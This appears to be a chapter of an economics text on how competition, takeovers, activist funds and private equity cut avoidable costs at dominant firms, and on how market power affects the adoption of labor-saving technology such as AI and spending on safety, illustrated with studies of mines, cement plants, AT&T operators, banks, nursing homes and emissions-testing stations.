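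He suggested that the two sides may have been unable to agree on how to divide the savings, or may not have trusted each other to keep an agreement. Suppose new rules would save a mine 10 million a year and cost its workers 6 million in lost jobs and harder work. Both sides would gain if the company paid the workers 8 million a year. But once the repair workers had left, the company could stop paying when the contract expired, or the town could raise its taxes. The workers might therefore refuse. If the mine will otherwise close, they may accept the new rules without compensation, so the lack of trust no longer matters.

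Greenwood and Weiss (2018), in *Mining Surplus*, offered a different explanation, in which the company and the union waste nothing from their own point of view. They bargain over wages, effort and the number of jobs, and choose the combination that maximizes

company's profit × union's welfare.

The union values its members' wages, their rest and the size of its membership. It takes part of large monopoly profits as extra jobs and easier work, and can get less of both when competition shrinks those profits.

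Greenwood and Weiss fitted this model to Canadian data, along with a version in which the company hires workers in a competitive labor market.

| Percentage change after the crisis | Canadian mines | Bargaining with a union | Competitive labor market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +68 | +68 | +3 |
| Wages (data relative to trend) | −17 | −20 | 0 |
| Output | −8 | −9 | −44 |
| Hours worked | −45 | −46 | −45 |
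| Price of ore | −51 | −52 | −3 |

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose seven parameters to match eight figures. With the values they chose, a mine that hires 10 percent more workers gets only about 0.5 percent more labor. Their results imply that each worker's effort rose by only about 2 percent, so nearly half the workforce could leave with hardly any loss of labor. The results also imply that the mines' capital fell by more than half, whereas Schmitz's Canadian figures show a fall of 14 or 29 percent, depending on the measure.

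In another version, the company and its workers bargain only over wages and effort, and the company then decides how many people to employ. This version fits the data about as well, although such a bargain can leave both sides worse off than they need to be. The data therefore don't settle whether both sides could have gained from changing the rules before the crisis.

### Cement plants and the collapse of a union

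American cement plants also faced little competition in their local markets, because cement is expensive to move over land. Dunne, Klimek and Schmitz found in *Does Foreign Competition Spur Productivity?* (2010) that the industry's total factor productivity fell by over 10 percent between the late 1950s and the early 1980s. Foreign producers then began offering cement at large discounts. In 1984, Southern California plants charged about $60 a ton, while Japanese cement cost $32 at the port. Productivity rose by about 35 percent between the mid-1980s and 1996, mostly through improvements within plants.

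Dunne and his coauthors collected union contracts from 96 of the roughly 150 US plants. A common clause protected workers from losing their jobs when a plant bought new equipment or introduced new methods. Most of the restrictive clauses dated from the 1960s, and nearly all plants dropped them in the mid-1980s. Productivity had been growing in the decade or so after the Second World War, before the clauses spread. Slack may therefore build up long after a firm gains market power, once someone inside the firm finds a way to claim the rents.

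Syverson (2009) commented on an early version of the study in *Does Foreign Competition Spur Productivity?* He thought it was clear that workers had captured the rents through union power, but not why they had done so in this form.

Plants far from any port improved about as much as those that faced imports directly. Dunne and his coauthors explain that cheap imports weakened the national union, which ceased to exist in May 1984, so inland managers could challenge work rules too. They acknowledge that the political climate after the air traffic controllers' strike also hurt unions. The same union had organized most Canadian plants, where work rules loosened less and productivity grew more slowly. This comparison suggests that work rules mattered, but it can't separate the effects of imports and American politics.

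### Prices fall before costs

Incumbents can respond before a rival arrives, as airlines did on the 704 routes that Goolsbee and Syverson studied. Once Southwest Airlines served both airports on a route, it had an 18.5 percent chance of starting to fly between them in any quarter. At that rate, the chance that Southwest had entered the route would pass one-half within a year.

By the time Southwest was operating at the airports at both ends of a route, but not yet flying it, incumbents' fares on that route were 17 percent lower than two to three years earlier. The reduction eventually reached 29 percent after Southwest started flying the route. Fares began to fall about nine months before Southwest opened at the second airport, probably because airlines announce new service months in advance.

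The threat of imports lowered cement prices in a similar way. Dunne and his coauthors describe a joint venture to bring Spanish cement to Minneapolis, which ended before any cement arrived. Iowa plants, which supplied Minneapolis, cut their average price by over 10 percent between 1984 and 1986.

An airline or a cement plant may be able to cut its price by accepting a lower margin, but the Great Lakes mines faced a price that many could not match without changing how they worked. Even then, they didn't remove all their slack at once. The National mine in Minnesota survived the 1980s but came close to shutting down again in 1993. New owners bought it on the condition that its work rules change further, and its productivity surged.

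A credible threat of closure can thus remove costs that a firm has kept for decades, but so can new owners. In 1986, new owners replaced the senior managers of Robe River, an Australian iron ore mine that was in no danger of closing. The new managers abruptly abolished its restrictive work rules and overcame resistance from the union and the regional government within a few months. Labor productivity tripled, and output rose by about 75 percent in five years. Australia's other mines, which had neither a threat of closure nor new owners demanding change, kept their rules for many more years.

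## Takeovers, activist investors and private equity

Robe River tripled its labor productivity because its new owners wanted more profit, not because the mine was about to close. Investors can also raise productivity at other firms whose customers tolerate their costs. A buyer can acquire the whole company, an activist fund can buy a small stake and campaign for cuts, and a private equity fund can buy the company with borrowed money. Whether they try depends largely on how much they could save and who controls the shareholder votes.

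### What a wasteful firm is worth to a buyer

Suppose a company earns 50 a year, and investors value it at ten times its earnings, or 500. It also has avoidable costs of 10 a year. Ignoring tax, a buyer who eliminates them raises earnings to 60 and the company's value to 600. The company is therefore worth 100 more to her than to its present shareholders.

She keeps only 10 of that if she has to pay 15 percent more than the market price, plus 15 in fees, because the takeover then costs her an extra 90. If the avoidable spending were only 8 a year, she would lose 10, so she wouldn't bid. The company's managers can therefore waste up to 9 a year, or 18 percent of its earnings, without prompting her to bid.

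Jensen (1986) reported in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that investors who took listed companies private paid average premiums of over 50 percent. At that premium, the managers could waste 26 a year without risking a buyout. But sellers probably hold out for more when they expect large savings, so a less wasteful company might sell at a lower premium.

If a firm earns 5 per unit but could earn 20 without waste, a buyer who removed the waste would quadruple the firm's value, and that gain would cover almost any takeover premium. Takeovers are therefore better suited to removing waste that is large relative to profit than to cutting waste at a very profitable firm.

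### Free cash flow and debt

Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash a firm has left after funding every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Shareholders want this money paid out, but managers often prefer to keep it, because they want the company to grow and because they can then fund their plans without justifying them to investors. Jensen expected the conflict to be severe in firms with large rents, which generate a lot of spare cash and face weaker pressure from customers.

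His main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had a combined cash flow of $48.5 billion. The industry had too much capacity and needed to shrink, but managers kept spending heavily on exploration. By various estimates, each dollar they spent added reserves worth only 60 to 90 cents. They also bought unrelated businesses, including a retailer (Mobil) and an office equipment maker (Exxon).

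Takeovers then forced companies to cut back. Shareholders gained over $17 billion from three large mergers. Phillips and Unocal stayed independent, but the threat of a takeover led them to cut investment and return cash to shareholders.

These gains overstate the waste removed if some of the money came from taxpayers or workers. Interest payments reduce a company's tax bill, and Jensen acknowledged that the scholar Louis Lowenstein gave taxes a major role in explaining the gains. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that hostile buyers also profit by breaking informal promises that earlier managers made to workers.

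Managers can promise to pay out future cash as dividends but later break the promise. If the company instead borrows money and gives it to shareholders, lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court when it fails to pay. Jensen considered this discipline most valuable in companies with plenty of cash and few good investments.

Grossman and Hart (1982), in *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives*, showed that even perfect competition may not discipline managers if the firm has no debt. Suppose a firm needs 100 for a project that will return exactly 100 in present value. If it raises this by selling shares, its managers can cancel the project and spend the 100 on themselves. The shareholders lose everything, but nobody can force the firm into bankruptcy. If the firm borrows the 100 instead, any plan except the most profitable one leads to bankruptcy.

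In their model, managers weigh the benefits they take from the firm against the risk of losing them in bankruptcy. In a simplified version, a well-run firm would earn 100, and luck adds or subtracts up to 20, with every amount equally likely. The manager enjoys whatever she wastes, but only if the firm can pay its debt. The table shows the amount of waste that maximizes her expected benefit.

| Debt due | Waste | Chance of bankruptcy |
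|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0% |
| 60 | 30 | 25% |
| 80 | 20 | 50% |

Doubling the debt halves the waste but gives the firm an even chance of bankruptcy. Managers may still choose to borrow, because investors pay more for a firm whose managers stand to lose if it goes bankrupt. Grossman and Hart compared this to an accused person posting bail to show that he will return for trial. A higher share price also makes the firm more expensive to take over.

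### How managers protect themselves

Managers can make themselves costly to replace. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, described a railroad chief executive who invests spare cash in the railroad because she runs railroads better than any likely successor. Suppose she spends 100 on new track that will bring in 90 under her and 60 under anyone else. The shareholders lose 10 on the investment, but dismissing her would now cost them another 30, so she can demand higher pay or more freedom. Hiring unnecessary staff wouldn't protect her, since a successor could dismiss them.

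Legal defenses make it harder for outsiders to gain control. On a staggered board, only a third of the directors usually face election each year, so a hostile buyer needs two annual meetings to win a majority. Some companies also have classes of shares with different voting rights. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 votes against everyone else's 90 and can't be outvoted.

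The law firm WilmerHale (2026) compared takeover defenses at established companies at the end of 2025 with those at companies that had recently gone public and raised at least $50 million.

| Defense | S&P 500 | Russell 3000 | Recently listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | 10% | 36% | 88% |
| Shares with unequal votes | 8% | 9% | 23% |
| Active poison pill | Under 2% | Under 2% | None |

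The last row leaves out shadow pills, so it understates how well protected companies are. But Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses* explains that companies generally avoid pills lasting more than a year. A buyer can also get around a pill by persuading shareholders to elect directors who favor the bid. A staggered board slows this down, so the two defenses work best together.

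### The decline of hostile bids

Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2014), in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, counted completed takeovers of US listed companies outside finance, utilities, railroads and airlines. They classified a takeover as hostile if the target had resisted an unsolicited bid. Hostile deals made up 40 percent of takeovers in 1967 but have averaged less than 5 percent since the late 1980s. A company's chance of being taken over by a hostile buyer was 0.52 percent in 1973 and 0.23 percent in 1987, and it was never more than about 0.1 percent in any year between 1995 and 2013.

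More recent figures use broader definitions. Kirman, Goldfeld and Tetelbaum (2026), in *Current Developments in Takeover Law and Practice*, put hostile and unsolicited deals at about 7.5 percent of global merger activity in 2025, down from 11 percent in 2024. One of the 2025 deals started the contest for Warner Bros. Discovery, which Paramount Skydance won with a bid of $110 billion.

A low number of hostile takeovers could mean that managers no longer fear them, or that managers avoid them by keeping costs down. Another explanation, from Burkart, Lee and Voss (2025) in *The Evolution of the Market for Corporate Control*, is that activists have taken over much of the hostile bidder's role.

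A hostile bidder has trouble profiting from the improvements she makes. Suppose a company has 100 shares that trade at 10 each and would be worth 12 each under better managers. If she offers 11, each small shareholder has a reason to refuse, because his share will be worth 12 if enough others sell. If she offers 12, she makes nothing on the shares she buys. An activist who already owns 5 shares can instead push the company to sell itself, and gains if any buyer pays more than 10. That buyer is often a private equity fund. According to Burkart and his coauthors, activist hedge funds ran fewer than 10 campaigns in 1994 and around 200 in 2018.

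### What activist funds change

Activists ask for changes such as cost cuts, larger payouts to shareholders, new directors, and the sale of a division or the whole company. Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas studied American hedge fund campaigns from 2001 to 2006. The funds achieved at least part of what they wanted in two-thirds of cases, and share prices rose by about 7 percent around the announcement. Payouts, operating performance and chief executive turnover rose afterward.

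Brav, Jiang and Hyunseob Kim later used census data to study the factories of targeted companies. They found in 2015 that productivity rose over the three years after a campaign. Employees produced more per hour, but they worked fewer hours and their wages stagnated, so shareholders seem to have received most of the benefit.

The long-run effects of activist campaigns are disputed. Lucian Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang followed about 2,000 campaigns for five years and found no sign that early gains reversed. But activists often choose companies that have had a few bad years, and such companies tend to recover anyway. Suppose a target's return on assets falls from 8 to 4 percent and then recovers to 6. If similar companies without an activist also recover to 6, the activist has achieved nothing.

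Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure made this kind of comparison in 2019 and found no unusual improvement in operating performance. They also found that the smallest fifth of targets, with an average market value of $22 million, accounted for the positive long-run share returns. The evidence that activists make large companies more efficient is therefore weak, although activists can clearly get some large companies to cut costs.

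Activists can pursue savings too small to justify a takeover. HedgeCo.Net's *Starboard Built a Stake in Solstice Advanced Materials* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the fund Starboard Value asked a chemicals company worth $9.6 billion to cut about $100 million of overhead. Valued at ten times earnings, that saving would, before tax, add about a tenth to the company's value. A buyer paying a normal takeover premium would probably lose money, but a fund that bought its shares at the market price would not.

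### Campaigns at technology companies

Fiserv, a payments company worth about $25 billion, had planned to save $500 million a year by 2029. In September 2026, the activist fund Jana Partners asked for $1.25 billion instead, according to Hedgeweek's *Jana presses Fiserv for bigger cost cuts and Palantir tech overhaul*, citing Reuters. Jana also wanted Fiserv to use software from Palantir, a data and AI company, to simplify its systems and spend less on older suppliers. If Fiserv paid 25 percent tax on the additional $750 million, and investors valued the rest at ten times earnings, its value would rise by $5.6 billion, or more than a fifth.

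In November, Fiserv raised its target to $1 billion. *What Fiserv (FISV) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) also reported an adjusted operating margin of 31.2 percent, so the company was not cutting costs to avoid an operating loss. Its share price had fallen by more than half in a year, which gave investors a reason to demand changes.

Jana's letter can't explain all the cuts. Fiserv had reportedly shed 3,000 employees and contractors since June, when a new chief executive took over, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Fiserv Reportedly Eliminates 3,000 Positions Since June* (2026). But Jana had owned shares since late 2025 and may have influenced the company before writing the letter.

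Starboard also pressed the design-software company Autodesk for higher margins. In February 2025, Autodesk announced that it would cut about 1,350 jobs, or 9 percent of its staff, and invest more in AI, though it did not attribute the cuts to Starboard. *The Billionaire Move Nobody Saw Coming* (South, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Starboard had sold all its shares in Autodesk and in Salesforce, a larger software company. An activist's pressure can therefore end within a few years, while jobs cut during that time may not be restored.

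More activist campaigns seem likely. Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026) describes a surge in campaigns about mergers and acquisitions in the first half of 2026, and says activists increasingly use AI to find targets.

### Private equity and jobs

A private equity fund buys whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and sells them after a few years. In the buyouts Jensen described, companies often had ten times as much debt as equity, and top managers commonly received 15 to 20 percent of the shares. Managers therefore had to find cash for interest and kept part of anything they saved. Debt was a much smaller share of the price in the largest buyout so far, the $55 billion purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts, which involved a $20 billion loan commitment.

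Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen used the World Management Survey to compare management in firms with different owners. Companies owned by private equity scored higher than family firms, government-owned firms and other private companies, and about as high as listed ones. Private equity funds may improve management, but they may also choose companies that are already well run.

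Steven Davis and his coauthors followed thousands of American buyouts between 1980 and 2013 and compared each company with similar ones that had not changed hands. Over the next two years, employment fell by 13 percent at companies that had been listed on a stock exchange but rose by 13 percent at those that had been privately held. Labor productivity, measured as revenue per worker, rose by about 8 percent on average. Jensen would expect the most slack in listed companies with scattered shareholders, so the job losses there fit his theory.

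In an earlier study, published in 2014, Davis and his coauthors found that productivity rose mainly because the new owners closed less productive sites faster and opened more highly productive ones. This resembles the selection effect, except that it happens within a single company and the owners, rather than customers, decide which sites close.

### When the removed cost was nursing care

Higher revenue per worker doesn't show that customers are served as well as before. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta tested this in a 2021 study of American nursing homes. They looked at short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people.

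Sicker patients might choose different nursing homes, so simply comparing death rates could mislead. The researchers instead used how far each patient lived from the nearest homes under each type of ownership, since people tend to choose one nearby. Going to a home owned by private equity raised the probability of dying during the stay or within 90 days afterward by about 10 percent. The researchers estimated that this amounted to 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

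After the buyouts, the new owners cut nursing staff who had kept patients alive, and the nursing homes complied less well with care standards. The homes spent more on interest, rent and fees to their owners, and the cost to taxpayers per patient rose by 11 percent.

Nursing homes are unusual in that patients can rarely judge the quality of care beforehand and the government often pays. But the same problem can arise wherever customers can't see what a cost pays for. In the earlier example of two firms, reviewers lowered the yearly risk of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. An owner who dismissed the reviewers and planned to sell after five years, about the recent average holding period for private equity, would have an 86 percent chance of selling before an accident happened.

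### Which dominant firms are exposed

A dominant firm is most exposed when it has one vote per share, no controlling owner, a disappointing share price and a value in the tens of billions of dollars or less. Fiserv was in roughly this position. Its large profits didn't protect its costs, because investors compared those profits with what the company could have earned.

Size protects a firm from being bought. The largest buyout on record is $55 billion, so no fund could easily buy a company worth a trillion dollars. An activist investor with 0.1% of the shares can still criticize management and campaign for change, but it needs the support of other large shareholders, who may see no reason to interfere while profits are growing.

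Founders can ignore such campaigns if they control the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin do together at Alphabet. They may still choose to cut costs. Founders usually own many shares, so waste costs them far more than it costs a hired manager, and they need a high share price to pay employees in stock. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had collapsed, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking the company to reduce staff costs by at least 20 percent. Zuckerberg could have refused, but Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November and 10,000 more the following March.

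Nonprofit control can block a takeover. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business, so nobody can buy control without its consent. But Jensen noted that fast-growing companies without free cash flow have to raise money from investors regularly, and investors judge their plans each time. A nonprofit that needs billions in new capital may therefore have to accept investors' views on costs. If its company funds itself, the nonprofit can keep a cost for as long as its directors want.

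## Market structure and the adoption of labor-saving technology

New technology can make a once-necessary cost avoidable. If a machine can do for 60 what a worker does for 80, a firm that keeps the worker now has costs above the minimum, even if it wasted nothing before. Competition may force a small firm to buy the machine, while a dominant firm can afford to wait. But the dominant firm may also gain more from the machine, because the savings apply to a larger output. In theory, then, dominant firms could adopt the technology either later or sooner than small ones, and the evidence differs between industries.

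### Why a monopolist might wait or hurry

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopoly has less reason than a competitive industry to pay for a new technology, because it sells less. The monopolist in the Hicks example can sell q units at a price of 120 − q. At a unit cost of 80, she sells 20 units and earns 400. If a machine lowers her unit cost to 70, she sells 25 units at 95 and earns 625, so the machine is worth 225 to her.

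If many firms served the same customers, the price would be 80 and they would sell 40 units without earning any rent. If one of them got exclusive use of the machine, it could charge just under 80, take the whole market and earn almost 400, so it would pay far more for the machine than the monopolist would. The monopolist gains less because most of her new profit only replaces profit she already had, which economists call the replacement effect.

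If every firm can buy the same machine, or subscribe to the same AI model, no firm earns a large profit from adopting it. The price falls toward 70, and a firm with costs of 80 has to adopt the machine or close. Competition can still speed up adoption, but the motive is fear of closure rather than the prospect of a large profit.

Economists associate the opposite view, that large firms with market power are better innovators, with Joseph Schumpeter. One argument for it is that a large firm can spread a fixed cost over more units. Suppose a system costs 1 million to install and saves 2 per unit. A firm that sells a million units would save 2 million, for a net gain of 1 million. If ten firms shared those sales equally, each would save only 200,000, so none would buy the system. This advantage comes from sales volume, and a firm can sell a lot without having much power over its price. The advantage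 also shrinks when suppliers charge by use, as many AI companies do, although the firm still has to pay to fit the technology into its work.

*Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) gives another reason for a monopolist to wait. Firms sometimes have to reduce output while they switch to a new technology, and the lost sales cost more when each carries a high margin. Losing 100 sales costs a firm 500 if its margin is 5 per unit, but 4,000 if its margin is 40. If the technology would later save either firm 2,000, the low-margin firm gains 1,500 by switching and the high-margin firm loses 2,000. This effect can arise even if the two firms sell the same quantity, so it adds to Arrow's.

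The Great Lakes iron ore mines may have changed their work rules when they did partly because a mine that is already idle has few sales to lose.

Disruption from adopting new technology costs a monopolist less if its customers wait because they have no other supplier. A firm can also limit the disruption by running the old and new methods side by side for a while, but it then pays for both.

A firm's power over wages gives it a separate reason to automate. Suppose a firm employs ten people at 100 each and has to pay everyone 102 to attract an eleventh. Hiring the eleventh worker raises the wage bill by 122, from 1,000 to 1,122, so a machine that does the same job for 110 saves money even though it costs more than the wage. *Monopsony and Automation*, a 2023 paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, develops this argument and concludes that such firms have stronger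 incentives to automate than firms that can hire at the going wage. A dominant employer in a small town may therefore replace workers sooner than its position in the product market would suggest.

### AT&T's telephone operators

AT&T dominated American telephone service for about a century and took almost as long to replace its operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical switch in 1889 and offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's network of companies. Bell did not reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Its managers valued the flexibility and personal attention of human operators. Independent companies adopted Strowger's switches first, especially in rural areas where switchboards were hard to staff around the clock.

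AT&T introduced its first dial telephones in 1919 and mechanized its last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the slow start largely to the number of other activities that depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. Before customers could dial for themselves, AT&T had to supply new handsets and directories and teach people to use them. It also had to change its telephone numbers, because callers were used to asking for an exchange by name. AT&T put letters on the dial so that callers could spell out the start of the name.

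Market size explains much of the remaining delay. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for a town with 1,000 subscribers and over a billion for a city with 45,000. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive in large cities, while small towns had little to gain from replacing it. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500.

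In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 percent. Companies hired more clerks and mechanics to do work that operators had done or that the new equipment required.

Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that a lack of competition caused the delay. Regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital, which gave it a reason to invest in equipment, because a larger investment could justify higher rates. They also think rivals would have split the market, leaving each company with fewer calls over which to spread the cost. As a parallel, they cite Macher and coauthors' study of cement plants, in which plants facing more competition were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

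They add that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and that Australia didn't close its last manual exchange until 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases can't show that competitive companies would have been equally slow.

The timing of adoption in the United States is also inconclusive. AT&T faced thousands of independent companies after its original patents expired in 1894, and a settlement with the government in 1913 effectively made it a regulated monopoly. It first advised its subsidiaries to adopt mechanical switching in 1917, after competition had weakened. By then the technology had also improved enough to match human operators on speed and accuracy.

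### Cash machines and ships

Banks allow a more direct test because they operate in many local markets. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, studied when banks installed cash machines. Among banks that did not yet have them, larger banks and those in more concentrated markets were more likely to install them, other things being equal. This supports Schumpeter's side of the argument, and the result for concentration suggests that size was not the only factor.

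*Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another study of cash machines, found that market concentration sped up adoption only while few banks in a market had the machines. A bank also became more likely to install them as more of its rivals did. Market power may therefore have helped the first banks to adopt, and rivalry may have led later ones to follow.

Cash machines saved tellers' time, but *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) suggests that banks also used them to attract customers from competitors. Concentration rose when large banks adopted the machines and tended to fall when small banks did. A bank might therefore have bought machines to win deposits, so results for cash machines may not apply to technology that only reduces staff.

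Monopoly seems to have had the opposite effect in American water transport. Schmitz and Holmes, in *Competition at Work*, found that monopoly was pervasive in the industry in the 19th and 20th centuries and led to high prices and inefficient technology. Competition from railroads lowered water transport prices and reduced the use of inefficient methods. The study covers unions as well as shipping companies. A union that shares a firm's rents has good reason to resist machines that replace its members, whereas a bank whose tellers have little bargaining power can install such machines more easily. The effect of market power on adoption may therefore depend on who inside the firm receives the rents.

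### Which firms use AI

Large firms use AI more than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from December 2025 to early May 2026. About 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

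Adoption varies about as much between sectors. By May, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 percent of retailers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50 to 60 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because the question changed. Until November 2025 it covered AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only to write advertisements might have answered no before the change and yes after it.

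These figures fit the argument about fixed costs, but they show the effect of size, not of market power. A retail chain with 250 employees may face fierce competition, while the only pharmacy in a village has fewer than five employees and no rivals nearby. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare firms of similar size in markets with different levels of competition, as Hannan and McDowell did for banks.

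AI may also change market structure. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, calibrated a model to US data and found that concentration can first rise and later fall as AI spreads. In the model, new and smaller users take market share from the incumbents once AI is common enough. Firooz, Leduc and Liu expect concentration to fall if adoption rises from its current level, so large firms' lead in AI use need not make them more dominant.

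### What happens to staff after adoption

So far, most firms that use AI have not cut jobs because of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of AI-using firms use it only to assist people with their tasks, and that 2 percent of firms had AI-related job cuts. Firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cuts, but 57 percent of users had AI in three or fewer business functions.

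Heavy users of AI have added workers faster than other firms. TechRepublic's *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals* describes a study by the corporate-card company Ramp, which can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. Two years after adopting AI, the firms that spent most on it employed 10.2 percent more people than similar firms that had not yet adopted it, and about 12 percent more in entry-level jobs. Light users showed no detectable change. A firm that expects to grow may both hire people and buy more AI, so the study doesn't prove that AI created the jobs. The results also mostly reflect older, much weaker models.

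Some large employers have made deep job cuts. In February 2026, the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. These figures do not show whether firms with market power are more or less likely to replace workers with AI.

### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, predict that firms with more competitors will replace more workers. In their model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its rivals bear part of the cost when that worker spends less.

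In the model, N identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to automate. Three quantities determine the result:

- The saving s is the wage minus the cost of having AI do the job.
- The demand loss ℓ is the amount by which the industry's revenue falls for each worker replaced. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost income that they recover through new jobs or benefits.
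- The integration cost kα rises with the share of jobs already automated, α, because firms automate the easiest jobs first.

The firms share the industry's revenue equally, so each bears only ℓ/N of the loss it causes. It keeps automating until the next job would cost as much to integrate as it would gain:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms could agree to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and choose (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between this choice and the one they make separately is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a single firm and grows with the number of firms.

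Suppose the wage is 100 and AI does the job for 50, so s is 50. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover a fifth of the income they lose, so ℓ is 40. Let k be 100. The last column compares each firm's profit with what it would earn if no firm automated.

| Firms | Lost revenue each firm bears per worker it replaces | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job |
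|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10% | +0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 30% | −1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 40% | −4.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 46% | −6.0 |

With ten firms, automation leaves everyone worse off, including the owners. No firm can avoid the loss by keeping its workers, because it would still lose revenue when its rivals replaced theirs and would also forgo its own savings. An agreement not to automate would fail for the same reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, which is 36 in this example.

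Whether firms automate at all can depend on the number of competitors. If the saving is only 10 and the demand loss is still 40, a firm gains from replacing its first worker only if it bears less than a quarter of the loss, so no firm automates when there are four or fewer. If a fifth enters and integration costs nothing, every firm replaces all its workers and loses 30 per job. A potential entrant that foresees this may stay out, so the threat of automation can protect the incumbents' market power.

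AI that produces more than the worker it replaces widens the gap further, because each firm also automates to take sales from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms automate.

The prediction reverses if workers who lose their jobs find better-paid ones. Automation then increases spending, but each firm receives only part of the benefit, so firms with more competitors automate less. The history of telephone operators gives some support to both possibilities. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that later generations of young women were as likely to work as earlier ones, because clerical and service jobs replaced the lost ones. But operators who were working when their city switched to dial were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later.

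The size of the effect depends heavily on λ, the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. A λ of one half is far too high for most industries. If a software company's employees spend a thousandth of their income on its products, the demand loss falls from 40 to 0.08. A monopolist then automates 49.9 percent of its jobs, and ten competitors automate almost exactly 50 percent.

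Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a one-industry model understates the problem, because dismissed workers also spend less in other industries. This makes the total loss larger, but a firm that dominates only its own industry still bears very little of it. Few companies are large enough for their own employees' spending to give them a reason to hold back on automation. For most dominant firms, the disruption of switching technology and the output over which they can spread the cost probably matter much more.

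## Spending on safety and inspection under competition

Competition can lead firms to keep or cut spending on safety, depending largely on who bears the harm and whether customers can judge safety before they buy. A firm soon learns whether replacing a clerk with software has saved money, but it may not learn for years what a dismissed safety inspector was preventing, and someone else may suffer the harm.

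### Who bears the harm

Suppose inspection adds 10 to the cost of each unit and prevents harm that averages 30 per unit.

- If the firm has to pay for the harm, inspection saves it 20 per unit. Rivals that skip inspection end up with higher costs, so competition favors the firms that inspect.
- If outsiders bear the harm, inspection is a gift to them. A monopolist that charges 100 and could produce for 80 can afford it. A competitive firm can't, because rivals that don't inspect will sell for 80.
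- If customers bear the harm and can judge safety beforehand, they will pay up to 30 more for an inspected product, so inspection helps the firm compete.

Customers who can't judge safety won't pay extra for it, so the firm has little more reason to protect them than to protect strangers. Many real cases are mixtures. In this example, inspection pays for itself once the law makes the firm pay for a third of the harm.

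### Emissions tests that drivers want to pass

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves the testing to private businesses, mostly repair shops, dealers and gas stations. Drivers choose where to have their cars tested and want to pass, but a lenient test harms the people who breathe the exhaust.

New York State fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price. They earn much more from repairs. A Jeep owner can spend over $2,200 a year on repairs, and about half of that is gross profit for the station. If failing a car lowers the chance of keeping that business by even 5 percentage points, the station loses about $55 on average, at least twice the fee.

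In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 through 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and controlled for the area and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars fail, that increase equals slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

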